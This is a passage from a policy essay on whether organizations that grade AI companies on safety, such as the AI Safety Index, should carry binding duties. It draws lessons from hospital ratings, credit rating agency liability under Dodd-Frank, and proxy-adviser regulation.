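The AI Safety Index is in a stronger position than Leapfrog was. It lists survey participation as an indicator, shows which companies answered, and publishes its grades for free. Leapfrog licensed its data and sold hospitals the right to use special logos, which helped the judge treat the hospitals as its consumers. But readers of the Index can't tell how much a company's grade fell because it didn't answer the survey. Given Russell's paid work in the Musk lawsuit, the institute should also be careful with its claim that it chose reviewers without conflicts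 of interest, because a false claim about process is easier to attack in court than a harsh opinion.

### Should the duties be binding?

The best argument for binding duties is that a rater can seriously harm an organization without answering to it. At St. Mary's, one of the five Florida hospitals, the share of patients who said they would choose it fell from 78% to 55% in less than a year. At another, walk-in emergency visits fell by about 15%, while ambulance arrivals, which patients usually don't control, fell by only 3%. Hospital executives who had reason to blame Leapfrog supplied these figures, but the difference between walk-ins and ambulances is fairly persuasive evidence that the rating deterred patients.

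Readers have little reason to prevent the harm that a mistaken grade does to a developer. If a mistaken F cost Mistral a large contract, Mistral would bear almost the whole loss, while each reader would lose very little by believing the grade. A binding duty to correct factual errors would give Mistral some protection without giving it control over the grade.

There are also strong objections to government enforcement. Ratings are a form of criticism, and governments shouldn't decide who may criticize powerful companies. EU lawmakers took this concern seriously enough to exempt academics and journalists who publish ESG ratings for non-commercial purposes. In the United States, courts might strike down some of the duties. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized.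 A law requiring a nonprofit to print Mistral's reply beside its F grade would face a similar challenge.

Money is another problem. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits for documents during its legal fight with Elon Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* counts at least seven, including the Future of Life Institute, which rates OpenAI, and Encode, run by Index reviewer Sneha Revanur. TheZvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes a member of Encode's small staff, who called this "the most stressful period of my professional life". *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, says insurers then refused to cover it.

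According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas to find conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. OpenAI had some reason to ask the Future of Life Institute, which received a large donation from Musk in 2015. But the Midas Project's founder says the group never took money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked. If raters routinely published their donors, companies would have a weaker excuse for demanding the raters' private files.

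A company's wealth doesn't excuse a rater's mistakes, and disclosure costs little. But that wealth is a much stronger reason not to let companies sue whenever a rater breaks a duty, because a small nonprofit could run out of money defending itself even if it won every case. Many US states have laws that let courts dismiss weak lawsuits against critics early, and some make the company pay the critic's legal costs. If lawmakers ever make the duties binding, they should leave enforcement to an independent regulator and give rated companies no new right to sue.

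### What liability did to credit ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act tested whether the threat of punishment makes raters more accurate. Credit rating agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions and therefore protected speech. The law made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. It also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to punish agencies.

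Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* compared corporate bond ratings from before and after July 2010, using ratings from 2006 to 2012 and controlling for market and economic conditions.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1 | 1.19 |
| Odds of a false warning | 1 | 1.84 |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.023% | 0.654% |
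| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.461% | 1.248% |

The first two rows set the odds before the law to 1. If 30% of bonds had been rated below investment grade, multiplying the odds by 1.19 would raise the share to about 34%. A false warning is a rating below investment grade on a bond that doesn't default within a year. Most risky bonds don't default that soon, so lower ratings will almost automatically produce more false warnings. The price falls after downgrades are better evidence that the quality of ratings declined, since investors reacted less to downgrades than before but about as much to upgrades.

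Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to uneven penalties. An agency could get into trouble if it rated a company highly and the company defaulted, but it was unlikely to be sued over a low rating for a company that survived. Agencies therefore had a reason to rate companies lower than the evidence justified. Investors understood this and gave the ratings less weight. The effects were larger in industries where the two biggest agencies faced less competition and had more reputation to protect.

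The law also made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in official offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings in the offering documents for those securities.

These findings cover corporate bonds, not the mortgage products that caused the crisis, and other studies found some benefits. *The Game Changer* reports that after the reform, companies near the investment-grade boundary became less likely to seek a third rating to support a new bond, which suggests the law reduced some shopping for favorable ratings. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found a drawback for companies too, because those with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated companies.

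Liability would probably push AI raters' grades up. A company may sue over an F, but hardly anyone would sue over an undeserved B. A rater worried about lawsuits would therefore give fewer Fs, and readers would learn to ignore its Bs. If lawmakers want accurate grades, they should penalize raters for hidden conflicts of interest and false claims about their process, but not for honest mistakes in judgement.

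Regulators can enforce conflict rules without deciding whether the ratings are too high. In 2019, for example, ESMA fined three companies in the Fitch group about €5.1 million in total, partly because they had rated companies that had a major Fitch shareholder on their boards.

### Proxy advisers and political enforcement

Proxy advisers resemble AI safety raters more closely than credit agencies do, because they also judge how companies behave. They tell shareholders how to vote on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have more than 90% of the US market, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by Ballotpedia.

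In 2020 the SEC adopted rules that required proxy advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. To avoid heavier filing requirements, the advisers also had to give companies their advice no later than clients received it, and help clients see the companies' responses. Those conditions closely match two of the duties AI raters could owe.

Two years later, under new leadership, the SEC dropped the conditions on company responses but kept the disclosure of conflicts. In 2024 one federal appeals court threw out that reversal and another upheld it. In July 2025 the appeals court in Washington ruled that selling voting advice isn't "soliciting" votes, which removed the legal basis for regulating the advisers under those rules. Nobody appealed, according to the law firm Freshfields, and five years of rulemaking and lawsuits left companies with almost no lasting right of reply.

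Politicians then tried other routes. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told three federal agencies to examine the advisers, but it made no immediate changes to enforcement, according to NCPERS's *The White House Executive Order on Proxy Advisors*. The Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had said it would not act against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when they base advice on nonfinancial factors, but in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis.

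Florida sued both proxy advisory firms for misleading consumers and breaking antitrust law, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals*. Some of the concerns are legitimate, since the two firms dominate the market and ISS has also sold services to companies whose votes it covers. But the complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*, also accused them of enforcing "controversial ideological mandates". An official who objects to a rater's opinions can use a rule about deception or competition to punish the rater.

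The pressure may be working. According to the law firm Skadden's *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence* (2025), Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting policy in 2027 and help clients write their own. Glass Lewis announced the change before Trump signed the executive order, but Skadden says it did so in anticipation of the order. Clients may get advice that suits them better, but they will lose a common standard that outsiders could examine.

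This history makes a statute for AI raters look risky. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their attitudes to regulation, a topic at least as political as board diversity. A rule forbidding regulators from interfering with raters' methods would help, but one written for a specialist regulator wouldn't bind an attorney general who brings a consumer protection case, so broader protection would have to cover other officials too.

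The SEC has recently put more of the responsibility on investors who use proxy advice. New guidance lets investment advisers decline to vote on some clients' shares (Almazora, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 2026). A day later, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). A similar rule for AI would require a government department that consults a safety grade to record its own reasons for choosing a supplier. This would reduce the harm from a bad grade without restricting what the rater can publish.

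### Do proposed rules for AI auditors reach raters?

Several recent proposals would make AI auditors more independent. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI systems, based partly on their independence from the industry, but it didn't pass that year. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test models, published AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, along with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

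None of these proposals would clearly cover a group that grades companies from public documents. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring secure access to non-public information, and AEF-1 covers people who test models. These limits are reasonable because an auditor with inside access can claim to have verified things that a rater can only read about. Companies also usually pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that unsolicited raters don't have.

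But raters could adopt the parts about independence. For example, they could promise that no donor or company can make funding depend on a result. People may also start working as both raters and auditors as the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors approaches. Someone who earns fees for auditing OpenAI shouldn't grade OpenAI or its close competitors.

### When heavier duties make sense

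For now, a pledge, a shared code and an outside review would enforce the duties at a cost most raters could bear. A rater should face heavier requirements if companies start paying it, or if people start using its grades to make important decisions. The table lists suggested thresholds for these requirements.

| Trigger | Extra requirement | Who should bear it | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
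| Rated firms pay the rater for grades, advice or logos | Separate the businesses and have an outsider review every edition | The rater | None of the four raters sells grades to companies, but SaferAI helped write G42's framework |
| A law or license depends on a grade | Independent appeals, full records and a regular review of the method | The government, and the rater if it agreed to the role | No clear public example |
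| A public buyer sets a minimum grade | Let suppliers prove their safety in other ways and challenge errors | The buyer | No clear public example |
| An insurer uses a grade to set prices or refuse cover | Tell the company and let it correct the facts | The insurer | No clear public example |

Some companies may already use the grades this way without outsiders knowing, because private contracts and insurers' pricing models are hard to see. A rater could ask everyone who licenses its data to report such uses.

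Lawmakers should put most of the burden on the organization that attaches consequences to a grade. If a state set a minimum grade for its suppliers, it might not tell the Future of Life Institute, which issued the grade, beforehand. It would be unfair to make the institute hire lawyers and run an appeals process because of a decision it didn't make. The state could run the appeals itself, or write its own safety requirements instead of using the grade.

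For decades, US regulators wrote credit ratings into federal and state rules, which gave the rating agencies influence that didn't depend on whether their ratings were accurate. The Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to remove those references, and they were still doing so in 2013. Keeping AI safety grades out of law from the start would be much easier than removing them later.

Fees are different because a rater chooses to accept them. A nonprofit that sells a company a "safest AI" logo should stop qualifying for the lighter rules on the day it signs the contract, even if the logo costs only a few hundred dollars. Small payments can grow, and a rater that depends on them will find it harder to give its customers a failing grade.
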